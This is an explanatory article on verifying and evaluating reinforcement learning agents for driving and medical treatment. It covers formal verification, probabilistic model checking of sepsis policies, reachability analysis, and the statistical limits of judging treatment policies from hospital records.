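With the original readings, the agent produced none of the six. The team then added increasing amounts of two kinds of noise to the laser measurements and ran 1,000 noisy versions of each test. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each measurement. Pixel noise replaces some measurements completely, as a broken sensor or raindrops might.

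Moderate noise led to dangerous outputs, including sharp left acceleration in 11 per cent of cases at one level of Gaussian noise. Stronger noise usually made violations rarer because the car stood still more often. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from collision penalties to move only when it was safe. But the strongest Gaussian noise also pushed many measurements outside the range used in training, so the car may have stood still by chance.

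None of these checks is a proof over a range of inputs. Each noise-free scene was a single fixed input with only one possible output, so running the network once would have given the same answer. The noise tests used random samples, so they are statistical. The team leaves input ranges to future work. The list of dangerous outputs also has gaps. Reversing towards the car behind at 0.6 throttle breaks neither rule, and an agent that never moved would pass all six checks.

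### Medical agents

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used the verifier VeriNet to check whole ranges of inputs. Their reinforcement learning agent steers a simulated endoscope through a colon. It receives the camera image as a four-by-four grid of brightness values and chooses to steer up, down, left or right, or to go straight.

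A nearby wall reflects more light, so a bright row at the top of the image means the wall above is close. The team required the agent never to steer towards a side whose squares had a brightness between 0.8 and 1 while the other squares were between 0 and 0.6. They compared ordinary training with training that also limited contact with the wall, and verified 300 agents from each. Both methods had a 100 per cent success rate at reaching the end of the colon.

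| Requirement | Violations after ordinary training | Violations after training with limited contact |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up into a wall | 300 of 300 agents | 221 of 300 |
| Do not steer down into a wall | 246 | 198 |
| Do not steer left into a wall | 80 | 53 |
| Do not steer right into a wall | 167 | 161 |
| Agents that met all four requirements | 0 | 3 |

In one case, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 turned a safe action into a dangerous one. The three successful agents did not pass by luck, as the best 3 of 300 might have in random tests, because each proof covers every input in the stated ranges. However, some of the failing agents may fail only on brightness patterns that no real colon would produce. The requirements also do not cover a wall with a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8.

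There appears to be no published proof of this kind for a drug-dosing agent trained by reinforcement learning. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for insulin dosing that predicts the patient's glucose after each possible dose. This safeguard operates during use and does not prove anything about the network.

The closest example is a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to imitate a simple dosing rule on 50 simulated patients, and suggests verifying a reinforcement learning version in future. Every 12 hours, the network reads the drug concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then chooses a dose. The current concentration plus the peak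 rise from the new dose must never exceed a safe limit. If the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 14, the dose may add at most 6. Because the rise is proportional to the dose, the verifier Marabou can check this requirement for every patient state in the stated ranges.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The vancomycin network has 192 hidden units and about 9,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sirman and colleagues state that Marabou can handle up to 68 million nodes, citing the report on the 2024 competition. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If the input range is narrow, most ReLUs stay in one case, so a huge image network may be easier to verify for tiny changes to one picture than a much smaller dosing network is across every possible patient.

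Large driving models are far larger than the vancomycin network. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, for example, has about 10 billion parameters, roughly a million times as many. Medical agents vary more in size. A sepsis agent that reads a few dozen measurements can use a network small enough for current tools to check, but SepsisAgent is a language model and presents much the same problem as the large driving models.

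Most of these large models are transformers, which multiply values computed from different parts of the input, so they can't be split neatly into linear cases. α,β-CROWN can calculate bounds for transformers, and the 2026 competition included a benchmark with a small image transformer. The survey by Marzari and colleagues still lists transformer policies as an open problem, partly because their decisions depend on histories of varying length.

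Checking a range also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. The parking agent uses 305 laser measurements for each decision, and halving the range of each one would create 2³⁰⁵ pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For camera images, even defining the right range is difficult. A small range around each pixel of one photograph covers slightly altered copies of that photograph, but not a photograph of a different closed ramp at night. The colonoscopy team avoided this problem by reducing each image to 16 numbers. A driving developer could similarly verify a small network that takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as inputs, but the proof would hold only if the perception system measured them correctly.

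### Safe steps and unsafe trajectories

The braking agent always brakes when the stopped car is 8 to 10 metres away and its own speed is 9 to 11 metres per second, but it can still crash. At 11 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 12.1 metres to stop, so starting to brake 8 metres away is too late.

The agent can also leave the range that the proof covers, and the proof, though correct, doesn't apply there. If the agent starts 10 metres from a stopped car at 9 metres per second and keeps braking at the same rate, it would stop with almost 2 metres to spare. But after about 0.7 seconds it has left the range. It is travelling at 5.4 metres per second with 4.8 metres left, and its score for accelerating overtakes its score for braking. From then on it alternates between accelerating and braking, and it hits the car at about 3 metres per second.

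For vancomycin, a proof about one dose does extend to the whole treatment. If the concentration is below the limit when the network chooses a dose, the requirement ensures that it stays below the limit even at its peak after that dose. The next dose comes only after that peak, when the drug from all earlier doses is declining, so the concentration is still below the limit and the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues used Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check this reasoning for any number of doses. The proof relies on Marabou's result about the network, which Rocq does not recheck, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the conclusion.

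The argument also depends on a simple model that treats the body as a single volume. The model assumes that the patient swallows the drug, whereas hospitals usually give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections. It also keeps the rate of elimination fixed, although a patient's kidneys may get worse during treatment. The requirement prevents only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would pass. The team did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

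The vancomycin proof works because every dose produces a single peak and then a decline. Blood pressure in sepsis has no such simple pattern, so a verifier must track the patient from one decision to the next, using a model of how each treatment changes the patient's state.

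## Checking whole courses of treatment in a probability model

A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning, lists the possible states of a patient or vehicle, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. Given such a model, a program called a model checker can calculate the probability that a whole course of treatment breaks a requirement, without sampling trajectories.

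### From a decision model to a Markov chain

Gross illustrates the method with a model of four states. A new patient can receive one of two treatments. The first leads to survival with probability 0.3 and otherwise to an intermediate state, from which the patient survives with probability 0.8. The second leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death.

No one can calculate the patient's chances from this model until someone chooses a treatment. A policy makes that choice in every state, which leaves only chance. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. If the policy gives the first treatment, the patient survives with probability

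0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

If it gives the alternative, the probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

In larger models patients can return to earlier states, so there may be infinitely many paths to add up. The model checker therefore writes one equation for each state. If x(s) is the probability of survival from state s, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, then

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′)

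where the sum covers all next states, and x is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Solving these equations together gives the probability of survival from every state. The solution includes even a sequence of events with a chance of one in a billion, which a tester who sampled trajectories would almost never see.

Some policies choose partly at random. Suppose a policy gives the first treatment 99 per cent of the time and the alternative 1 per cent of the time. The probability of survival is then 0.99 × 0.86 + 0.01 × 0.32, or about 0.855. A check that followed only the most likely action would report 0.86 and miss the bad choice. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore include every action the policy might take, weighted by its probability. In one collision-avoidance benchmark, including them all increased the model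 from 625 to 15,625 states and the computing time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. Following only the most likely action gave the same collision probability, 0.84.

The program runs the network on each state and records its output without analysing the network's internal calculations, so it can check networks far too large for a verifier such as Marabou. The number of states limits what it can check, and both states and actions must be discrete.

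### Stating requirements about the order of events

The temporal logic that Gross uses is probabilistic computation tree logic, which deals with the probabilities of sequences of events. The requirement that a patient survives without ever entering severe organ failure concerns the probability

P(¬severe U survived)

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". This is the probability that the patient avoids severe organ failure at every step until reaching survival. A hospital could require it to be at least 0.4, for example.

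If the intermediate state in the small model counts as severe organ failure, this probability is 0.3 for the first treatment and zero for the alternative. The first treatment saves 86 per cent of patients, but about two-thirds of the survivors have severe organ failure first. Rewarding an agent only for survival does not train it to choose a policy that spares patients organ failure.

A model checker can also find the highest and lowest probability of an outcome over all possible policies. To find the highest probability of survival, it compares every action in each state and keeps the best one. No agent can achieve a higher probability of survival in the same model.

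### Limits on what any sepsis policy can achieve

Gross applied these methods to the benchmark described in *ICU-Sepsis*, which is derived from the AI Clinician and uses about 17,000 patient records. The benchmark uses clustering to sort patients' conditions, each described by 47 measurements and other details, into 713 groups, and each group is a state in the model. Three more states mark the end of treatment. Gross added a starting state that assigns new patients to the groups in the same proportions as in the records, which makes 717 states. Every four hours the agent chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, so it has 25 possible actions. It receives a reward of 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

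Gross used COOL-MC, a tool that attaches clinical labels to the states and passes the model to the model checker Storm. A state gets the label for severe organ failure if its SOFA score, a standard measure of organ dysfunction, is in the top quarter.

| Outcome | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
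| Severe organ failure together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

The choice of policy can therefore change survival in this model by about 24 percentage points. The model checker optimises each figure separately, so a single policy may not achieve the best figure in every row.

Under every policy, at least 44 per cent of patients have severe organ failure at some point, and at least 53 per cent have low blood pressure. Gross calls these outcomes unavoidable, but the figures include patients who already have these conditions when treatment begins. Gross also finds that at least 5 per cent of patients die without ever having severe organ failure, "even under the most favorable policy". The policy that achieves this minimum may not be favourable, because it could lower the figure by letting patients develop severe organ failure before they die.

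### A trained policy that reaches the upper limit

Gross then trained a reinforcement learning agent on the benchmark. Its network first learned to copy the optimal policy that the model checker had found. During reinforcement learning, a shield replaced any proposed dose that wasn't on the list of all optimal doses with a random dose from the list. Under the trained policy, the probability of survival was 0.8751, equal to the upper limit.

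This result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can find good treatments by itself, because the agent had access to the best doses throughout its training. A network with roughly 800,000 weights can easily memorise the best dose for each of 713 patient groups. Without access to the best doses, five standard algorithms tested in *ICU-Sepsis* reached between 0.79 and 0.86 after training on hundreds of thousands of simulated patients.

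For a much larger model, no one could compute the optimal policy to use as a teacher. COOL-MC can still check a trained policy by building only the states that the policy can reach. Here the policy could reach all 717 states, but this method reduced the number of possible transitions from 112,821 to 35,045.

The model checker also calculates the share of patients who receive each treatment at least once. The policy chooses the highest dose of both fluid and vasopressor in 2.8 per cent of states, or about 20 of the 717, but about 10 per cent of patients receive that combination at some point. It chooses maximum fluid without a vasopressor in 20 per cent of states, but 54 per cent of patients receive that treatment at some point.

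These figures differ because a patient passes through many states, and some states are much more common than others. Under an optimal policy, a course of treatment lasts about 11 steps. If each step were equally likely to lead to any state, about 27 per cent of patients would receive the highest combined dose. The true figure is lower, probably because the states that call for this dose are less common than average or because the same patients return to them. A tester therefore cannot tell from a table of doses how many patients will receive a rare one.

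The highest combined dose may be right for those patients. A more direct safety question is how often the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. Gross gives this question as an example, but the paper does not report the answer. The same Markov chain could be used to calculate it, along with how many patients go from no vasopressor to the highest dose in one step, the hazard that Jia and colleagues studied.

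Gross next examined which information the policy uses. Removing the input for fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival more than removing any other input. In 93.4 per cent of states, shuffling that input changed the policy's decisions more than shuffling any other. Gross concludes that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could be dangerous if, for example, nobody had recorded the fluid a patient received in an ambulance.

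Another possible explanation is that the previous fluid dose is the easiest way for the network to tell groups of patients apart. Each group has one fixed set of 47 values, so the network only has to recognise the group, and relying on the previous dose has no downside inside the model. Testing the policy on individual patients whose previous dose is unusual for their condition would help show which explanation is right.

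### Doses that doctors rarely gave

The probabilities in these results are exact for the benchmark, but the benchmark is an estimate. If doctors gave a certain dose 50 times in some state, and the patient moved to a particular next state 10 of those times, the benchmark gives that move a probability of 0.2. The records contain roughly 225,000 decisions, an average of only about 13 for each of the almost 18,000 combinations of state and dose. Doctors never tried many of these combinations.

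The designers accept a dose in a given state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. For any other dose, they use the average effect of the accepted doses. Suppose only three doses meet this threshold in some state, and patients given them survived 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The benchmark assigns 80 per cent survival to each of the other 22 doses, even if one of them would kill every patient.

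This is a sensible choice for comparing learning algorithms, but it hides the kind of action that a safety tester is looking for. Policy B's lethal dose would do no more harm here than an ordinary treatment does on average. A policy that picks doses at random achieves 78 per cent survival, the same as the doctors' estimated policy. The lower limit of 63.3 per cent is the worst result from treatments that doctors commonly used, so a policy could do worse with real patients.

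Gross's shield has the same weakness. In any state with only one accepted dose, the other 24 doses have exactly the same effect in the model as the accepted one. All 25 are then equally optimal, so the shield would allow any of them.

A tester can partly solve this problem by labelling every unaccepted dose as unsupported by evidence and computing the probability that a patient ever receives such a dose. This would be easy because the benchmark lists the accepted doses for each state. The result would not show whether the unsupported doses are harmful.

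Accepting rarer doses causes the opposite error. When the designers lowered the threshold from 20 to 5, the best achievable survival rose from 88 to 96 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the records. Under the policy that reached 96 per cent, treatment lasted almost 25 steps on average, compared with about 13 in the records. The designers suspect that this policy exploited rare doses that had good results by chance. For example, six good outcomes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61 per cent. When the designers removed doses at random, survival varied more with the lower threshold, which supports this explanation.

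The higher threshold reduces this problem but does not remove it. If none of 21 patients died immediately after a dose, the benchmark sets the probability of immediate death to zero, although the true risk could be as high as 13 per cent. The optimal policy also favours doses whose estimates happen to be too high, so the upper limit of 87.5 per cent is probably somewhat optimistic. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and treatment has changed since. The designers warn against using the benchmark to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning.

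### Following every possible path of a vehicle

A vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so no one can list all its states. Reachability analysis tracks sets of states instead. It starts with every state a trip might start in, then finds every state the vehicle could be in after one decision, after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains a collision, the agent is safe for that number of steps.

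Computing the sets exactly is usually impractical. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) computes slightly larger sets that are guaranteed to contain every state the vehicle could reach. As with bound propagation, a collision found in a larger set may be real, or it may occur only in states the vehicle can't reach.

The added part tends to grow with each step. Suppose a lane-keeping agent starts up to 1 metre to either side of the lane's centre, and each decision moves the car halfway back. After three decisions, the car is always within 12.5 centimetres of the centre. A simple tool might calculate that the agent can steer up to 0.5 metres in either direction, then combine every position with every steering command. This includes a car that is 1 metre too far left and steers another 0.5 metres left, which the agent would never do. The tool's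 limit on the car's distance from the centre therefore grows to 1.5 metres after one decision, 2.25 after two and 3.4 after three. The tool could not rule out a collision in the next lane, even though the car is getting closer to the centre.

Better tools, including the one by Everett and colleagues, track how the steering depends on the position. But the shape used to store the sets also causes errors. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls this the wrapping effect. Suppose a tool stores each set as an upright square, and the vehicle's motion rotates the set by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright square around the rotated one has twice its area. After eight steps the true set is back in its original position, but the tool's square has 256 times its area.

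Splitting the starting states into smaller pieces gives tighter limits but requires more analyses. If the simple lane-keeping tool checks 20 pieces separately, each 10 centimetres wide, its limit after three decisions falls from 3.4 metres to 29 centimetres.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, had to use much smaller pieces for a small racing car steered by reinforcement learning. They wanted to prove that the car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip of a hallway and drive around a corner for seven seconds without coming within 30 centimetres of a wall. They divided the strip into pieces 0.2 to 0.5 centimetres wide, and each piece took between one and three hours to check on average. Their tool could handle about 40 laser distance measurements, while the car's sensor produced 1,081. Only about a tenth of the time went on the neural network, and the rest went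 mostly on the car's movement and on working out which wall each laser beam would hit.

### When a proof fails

Reachability analysis can sometimes prove safety for an unlimited time. If every state the vehicle could be in after the next step already belongs to the current set, the vehicle can never leave that set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) applied this argument to five learned cruise controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Each controller divides the possible states into small cells and takes one fixed action in each, which makes it much easier to analyse than an ordinary neural network.

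When a proof failed, the program searched for an earlier decision that could have prevented the possible collision and changed the action only in the affected cells. All five repaired controllers passed, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The proofs assume the car in front drives at a constant speed, so they do not cover the sudden braking that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety accounts for.

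In another test, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 sampled trips, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing the action in 39 cells was enough to complete the proof. The sampled trips almost never entered some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the approximation was too loose.

A tester can investigate a failed proof by running many simulations from the region where it failed. *VESPA* (2026), which verifies decision-tree policies, simulated 1,024 trips from each of 2,737 starting regions that lacked a proof. In 98.6 per cent of these regions, at least one trip failed to reach its goal in time. Loose approximations could therefore explain at most 39 of the missing proofs. These failures were common enough for ordinary simulation to find, so the result does not show how often a missing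 proof is due to a failure too rare to appear in 1,024 trips.

A developer may also want to know how likely a failure is. For this purpose, Bacci and Parker combined reachability analysis with model checking in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested reinforcement learning agents that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart, with a 20 per cent chance at each step that the machine would carry out an action twice. Their program groups continuous states into boxes and treats each box as one state of a Markov decision process. The real state could be anywhere in its box, so the program assumes the worst case, which gives an upper limit on the failure probability.

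The pendulum model needed about 160,000 boxes for seven time steps, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. Seven steps would cover less than a second for a driving agent that makes ten decisions a second. Marzari and colleagues still list rare failures over long periods as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate the danger.

### When the model is wrong

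Ivanov and colleagues also drove their car in a real hallway. They had tried to verify twelve controllers, each using 21 laser measurements, and succeeded with seven. After they covered most of the reflective surfaces, the seven verified controllers completed 64 of 70 runs without hitting a wall, and the other five completed 45 of 50. Verification therefore did not predict which controllers would be safer, even under these favourable conditions.

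With the reflective surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers completed only 47 of 70 runs, and one of them crashed in all ten of its runs. A reflected laser beam made it seem that there was no wall ahead, a fault the model did not include. The team reproduced similar crashes in simulation by removing five laser measurements near the corner, but could not train a controller that coped with the missing data.

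For a sepsis model, researchers have to look for such errors in the records of past treatment.

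## Judging a treatment policy from hospital records

A hospital cannot safely test an unproven sepsis agent on thousands of patients, but it has records of patients whom doctors treated. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how those patients would have fared on the agent's doses. It works fairly well when the agent mostly does what doctors do, but is least reliable for unusual doses, which safety testers most need to know about.

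### The weight of a patient's record

Most methods adapt importance sampling. A driving tester decides which situations to oversample, but in a hospital the doctors chose the treatments years before the agent existed, so the analyst can only reweight what they did. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of one patient's record as

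w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …

with one factor for each decision. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses dose a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that doctors choose it, which the analyst has to estimate from the records.

Many treatment agents always choose the same dose in the same state, so π is 1 for that dose and 0 for every other. If doctors chose the agent's dose in 2 per cent of such cases, a patient who received it gets a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, and represents 49 others who received a different dose and get a weight of zero.

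The simplest estimate of the agent's value multiplies each patient's return by the patient's weight and averages over all n patients. Suppose 1,000 patients each need one decision, and the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death. We would expect about 20 of them to have received the agent's dose, each with a weight of 50. If 20 received it and 15 of them survived, the estimate is 15 × 50 / 1,000, or 75 per cent survival. But if 28 received it by chance and 21 survived, the estimate is 105 per cent.

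The weighted estimate prevents such absurdities by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

With 21 survivors among 28 patients, this gives 75 per cent. But the estimate is biased when few patients match. If only one does, the estimate must be either 0 or 100 per cent, whatever the true survival rate. The bias shrinks as more patients match.

Unequal weights also make the data less informative. The effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative. If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the ten are about as informative as 1.2 equally weighted patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that the largest weights go to courses of treatment that are likely under the new policy but that doctors rarely gave, so the effective sample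 can be much smaller than the number of records.

### How quickly the evidence runs out

The factors multiply over a patient's stay. If doctors choose the agent's action half the time at each of ten steps, they match it at all ten in one record out of 1,024. That record gets a weight of 1,024, and the others get a weight of zero. With ten thousand patients, only about ten records would contribute to the estimate. Over the 30 decisions of a five-day stay, about one record in a billion would match.

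Gottesman and colleagues measured the loss on real data. They trained a reinforcement learning agent on 80 per cent of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive-care records. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. These patients had unusually short stays, at 3.7 four-hour intervals against an average of 13, because fewer treatment decisions give clinicians fewer chances to differ from the agent. Even if all 25 had survived, the true mortality of patients like them could be as high as 11 per cent.

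Even a policy that always gave the dose doctors most often chose in each state kept only 167 of the 3,855 patients. No fixed rule can be closer to the doctors' practice, so the agent's choices were not especially unusual.

A single rare action is even harder to judge from the records. Those 19,275 patients account for about 250,000 decisions, and policy B would recommend its lethal dose in about 25 of them. If doctors gave that dose in 2 per cent of such cases, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 25 patients received it. A tester who reads through B's recommendations or checks them against a dose limit will still find all 25. But if no one has written such a limit, the outcomes in the records will probably not show that the dose is lethal.

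If doctors never gave a dose, b is zero and the records contain no patient to reweight. More records of the same practice would not help, because they would lack that dose too.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights. It estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect if a patient in state s receives dose a now and the agent's doses from then on. A neural network starts with arbitrary values for Q, and the program repeatedly adjusts them towards

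r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the recorded reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the state the patient reached next, and π(s′) is the dose the agent would choose there. The program can use every recorded decision, including those from patients whose doctors disagreed with the agent at every other step.

If doctors never gave the dose π(s′) to patients in states like s′, the records contain no outcomes that could correct the network's value for it, so the network estimates that value from doses and patients that look similar. Suppose it predicts 90 per cent survival for a dose with which only 40 per cent would survive. Each round of fitting passes the 90 per cent back to the earlier states that lead to s′, and the final estimate comes out too high. Fitted Q-evaluation has no built-in warning of this problem comparable to the tiny effective sample size that can alert an analyst using importance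 sampling.

Judging a policy from hospital records can also miss harmful behavior that the agent learned from those records. For instance, doctors sometimes withdraw treatment from a dying patient to spare them discomfort. An agent that learned to do the same to similar-looking patients who might recover would harm them. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that this method of evaluation mainly rewards imitation, and proposes counterfactual audits, which examine how an agent would respond if a patient's circumstances were different.

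Doubly robust methods combine a model's prediction with a reweighted correction for the model's errors. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that the correction still depends on the effective sample size. When few patients' treatment matched the policy, the estimate relies heavily on the model, and models tend to be optimistic. In the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, survival earned 100 points and death lost 100, with a discount of 5 per cent per step. The doctors' policy was worth about 30 points, and a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50. The learned model estimated the agent's score at 70, which would require the agent to save everyone and roughly halve the length of their stays.

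### The AI Clinician

These problems led to a public dispute over the AI Clinician, the agent whose hazardous choices Festor and colleagues later counted. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their starting point was that doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis, and that current practice probably harms some patients.

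The training data came from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The program assigned each four-hour block of a stay to one of 750 patient states. In each state, it could choose among the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor that the ICU-Sepsis benchmark later adopted. Komorowski and colleagues scored treatments from −100 to +100 by survival at 90 days and found the best policy by policy iteration. This method alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and improving its choice in each state until the choices stop changing.

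The agent's policy had a higher value than the doctors' by the weighted estimate. Most attention went to the simpler result that, in a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had happened to give the doses the agent would have recommended.

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, February 2019) challenged almost every part of this. The original team replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). Before the AI Clinician appeared, the paper by Gottesman and colleagues had examined a similar agent of their own, also with 750 states and 25 actions. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, co-wrote that paper, so the team knew most of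 the statistical objections in advance.

### Scores that favour doing nothing

Jeter and colleagues applied the weighted estimate to a policy of never giving either drug, and that policy usually scored higher than the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues also found, using one of their weighted methods, that never treating anyone seemed to beat every other policy they tried.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain that the estimate for a no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest, most of whom survive. They add that if the AI Clinician were exploiting the same bias, it would mostly recommend no treatment. Instead, it recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave.

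The explanation is right, but it restates the criticism. The method judges a policy by patients whose recorded treatment happened to match it, and they may differ from the patients it would treat. A policy that recommends drugs can have the same problem. The agent that Gottesman and colleagues tested recommended drugs, and its score came from 25 patients with very short stays.

Komorowski and colleagues also checked the model from which the agent learned by using it to simulate 2.5 million stays under the doctors' own policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the records, and the average length of stay also matched. This is good evidence that the model is accurate for common treatments. But a model could pass this test and still be badly wrong about doses doctors seldom gave, because those doses hardly affect the averages.

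The finding that patients did best when doctors matched the agent has a separate weakness, which is that policies that ignore the patient's condition can produce the same pattern. Researchers usually plot mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose the agent recommended, and the curve tends to form a U with its lowest point at zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced a U, and for vasopressors their curves were indistinguishable from the agent's.

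Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients. Four of the five dose levels are close to zero on the plot's scale, so subtracting the recommended dose hardly moves most patients, and the curve of mortality against the dose gap mainly shows that people on large doses die more often. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their version, which averaged the gap over each patient's stay. A patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match. They published a new plot based on total absolute differences, which removes that problem but not the influence of severity.

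### Unusual doses for the sickest patients

When Gottesman and colleagues trained a standard agent on the sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records show poor results for the usual treatments and contain almost no data on what happens without them. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a similar warning from Jeter and colleagues that common treatments for the very ill have consistently low values, while rare ones may have high values that are mostly noise.

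The noise matters because the agent searches for the highest value. Suppose the usual dose saves half of a group of very sick patients. Each of the other 24 doses would save only 30 per cent, and doctors have tried each of them on four patients. The chance that any given one of these doses saved at least three of its four patients is about 8 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 24 did so is 88 per cent. An agent that relied on the observed survival rates would then choose a dose with which 70 per cent of these patients would die.

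Komorowski and colleagues had anticipated this and allowed the agent to choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237, almost a third, they had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less. These figures don't show how many patients were in those states.

Jeter and colleagues were particularly concerned that the agent gave vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that doctors do not agree on when to start the drugs, and cited a randomised trial in which earlier norepinephrine improved control of shock. That trial treated people in septic shock, so it is weak evidence about patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues also conceded that the agent "could have learnt some incorrect decisions", and called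 the system "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

The two sides also argued over a single patient. Jeter and colleagues plotted a stay in which the patient's mean arterial pressure remained around 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, showing both the doses given and the doses their own agent suggested. Komorowski and colleagues objected to "proof-by-example" and noted that the critics had trained a different model on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. The second objection is stronger. As in driving, a single harmful recommendation is a legitimate counterexample, but only if it comes from the agent under test.

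The choice of states can change an agent's advice as much as the choice of patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 states five times, changing only the program's random starting point. The policies from the four later runs agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, and where two policies disagree, at most one can be right. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14 per cent.

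### What the doctor saw

A larger dataset would fix many of these problems, but not confounding by severity. For example, 100 patients might have identical records. Eighty look well to the doctor, who gives them a low dose, and 10 per cent of them die. The other 20 have cold, mottled skin, which nobody records. On a low dose 50 per cent of them would die, so the doctor gives them a high dose, and 40 per cent die.

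In the records, mortality was 10 per cent on the low dose and 40 per cent on the high dose. An agent that learns from them will give everyone the low dose, and off-policy evaluation will predict 10 per cent mortality. Actual mortality would be 18 per cent, compared with 16 per cent under the doctor. With a million such patients, the estimate would still be 10 per cent, with a very narrow confidence interval.

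No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every factor that affected both treatment and outcome, so Gottesman and colleagues advise asking clinicians what is missing. Researchers can also calculate how strong a missing factor would need to be to fully explain a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes one measure of this, the E-value, using the example of an agent that decides when to give vasopressin. An E-value of 1.46 means that an unrecorded factor could fully explain the result if it was associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. In the invented example, patients with mottled skin are five times as likely to die on the low dose, so an E-value of 1.46 does little to rule out a missing factor.

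The doctors' estimated value has a related flaw. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that these comparisons represent the doctors by a policy that picks treatments at random, in the proportions recorded for each patient state. Real doctors don't pick at random, and if they know more than the database does, they may get better results than the agent even when their estimated value is lower.

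### Four-hour blocks

Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician's four-hour time blocks and suggested a faster system that responds to each fall in blood pressure. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one block, and the agent would receive only a summary of that period. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is "quite coarse" but said the available data limited them.

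*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared the usual four-hour blocks with shorter and longer ones. Policies that made a decision every one or two hours performed best and most consistently overall, although the ranking changed with the training method. But shorter blocks make evaluation harder, because a stay of 13 four-hour decisions becomes 52 hourly ones. Unless doctors and the agent agree much more often at each step, even fewer records will match the agent's decisions throughout a stay.

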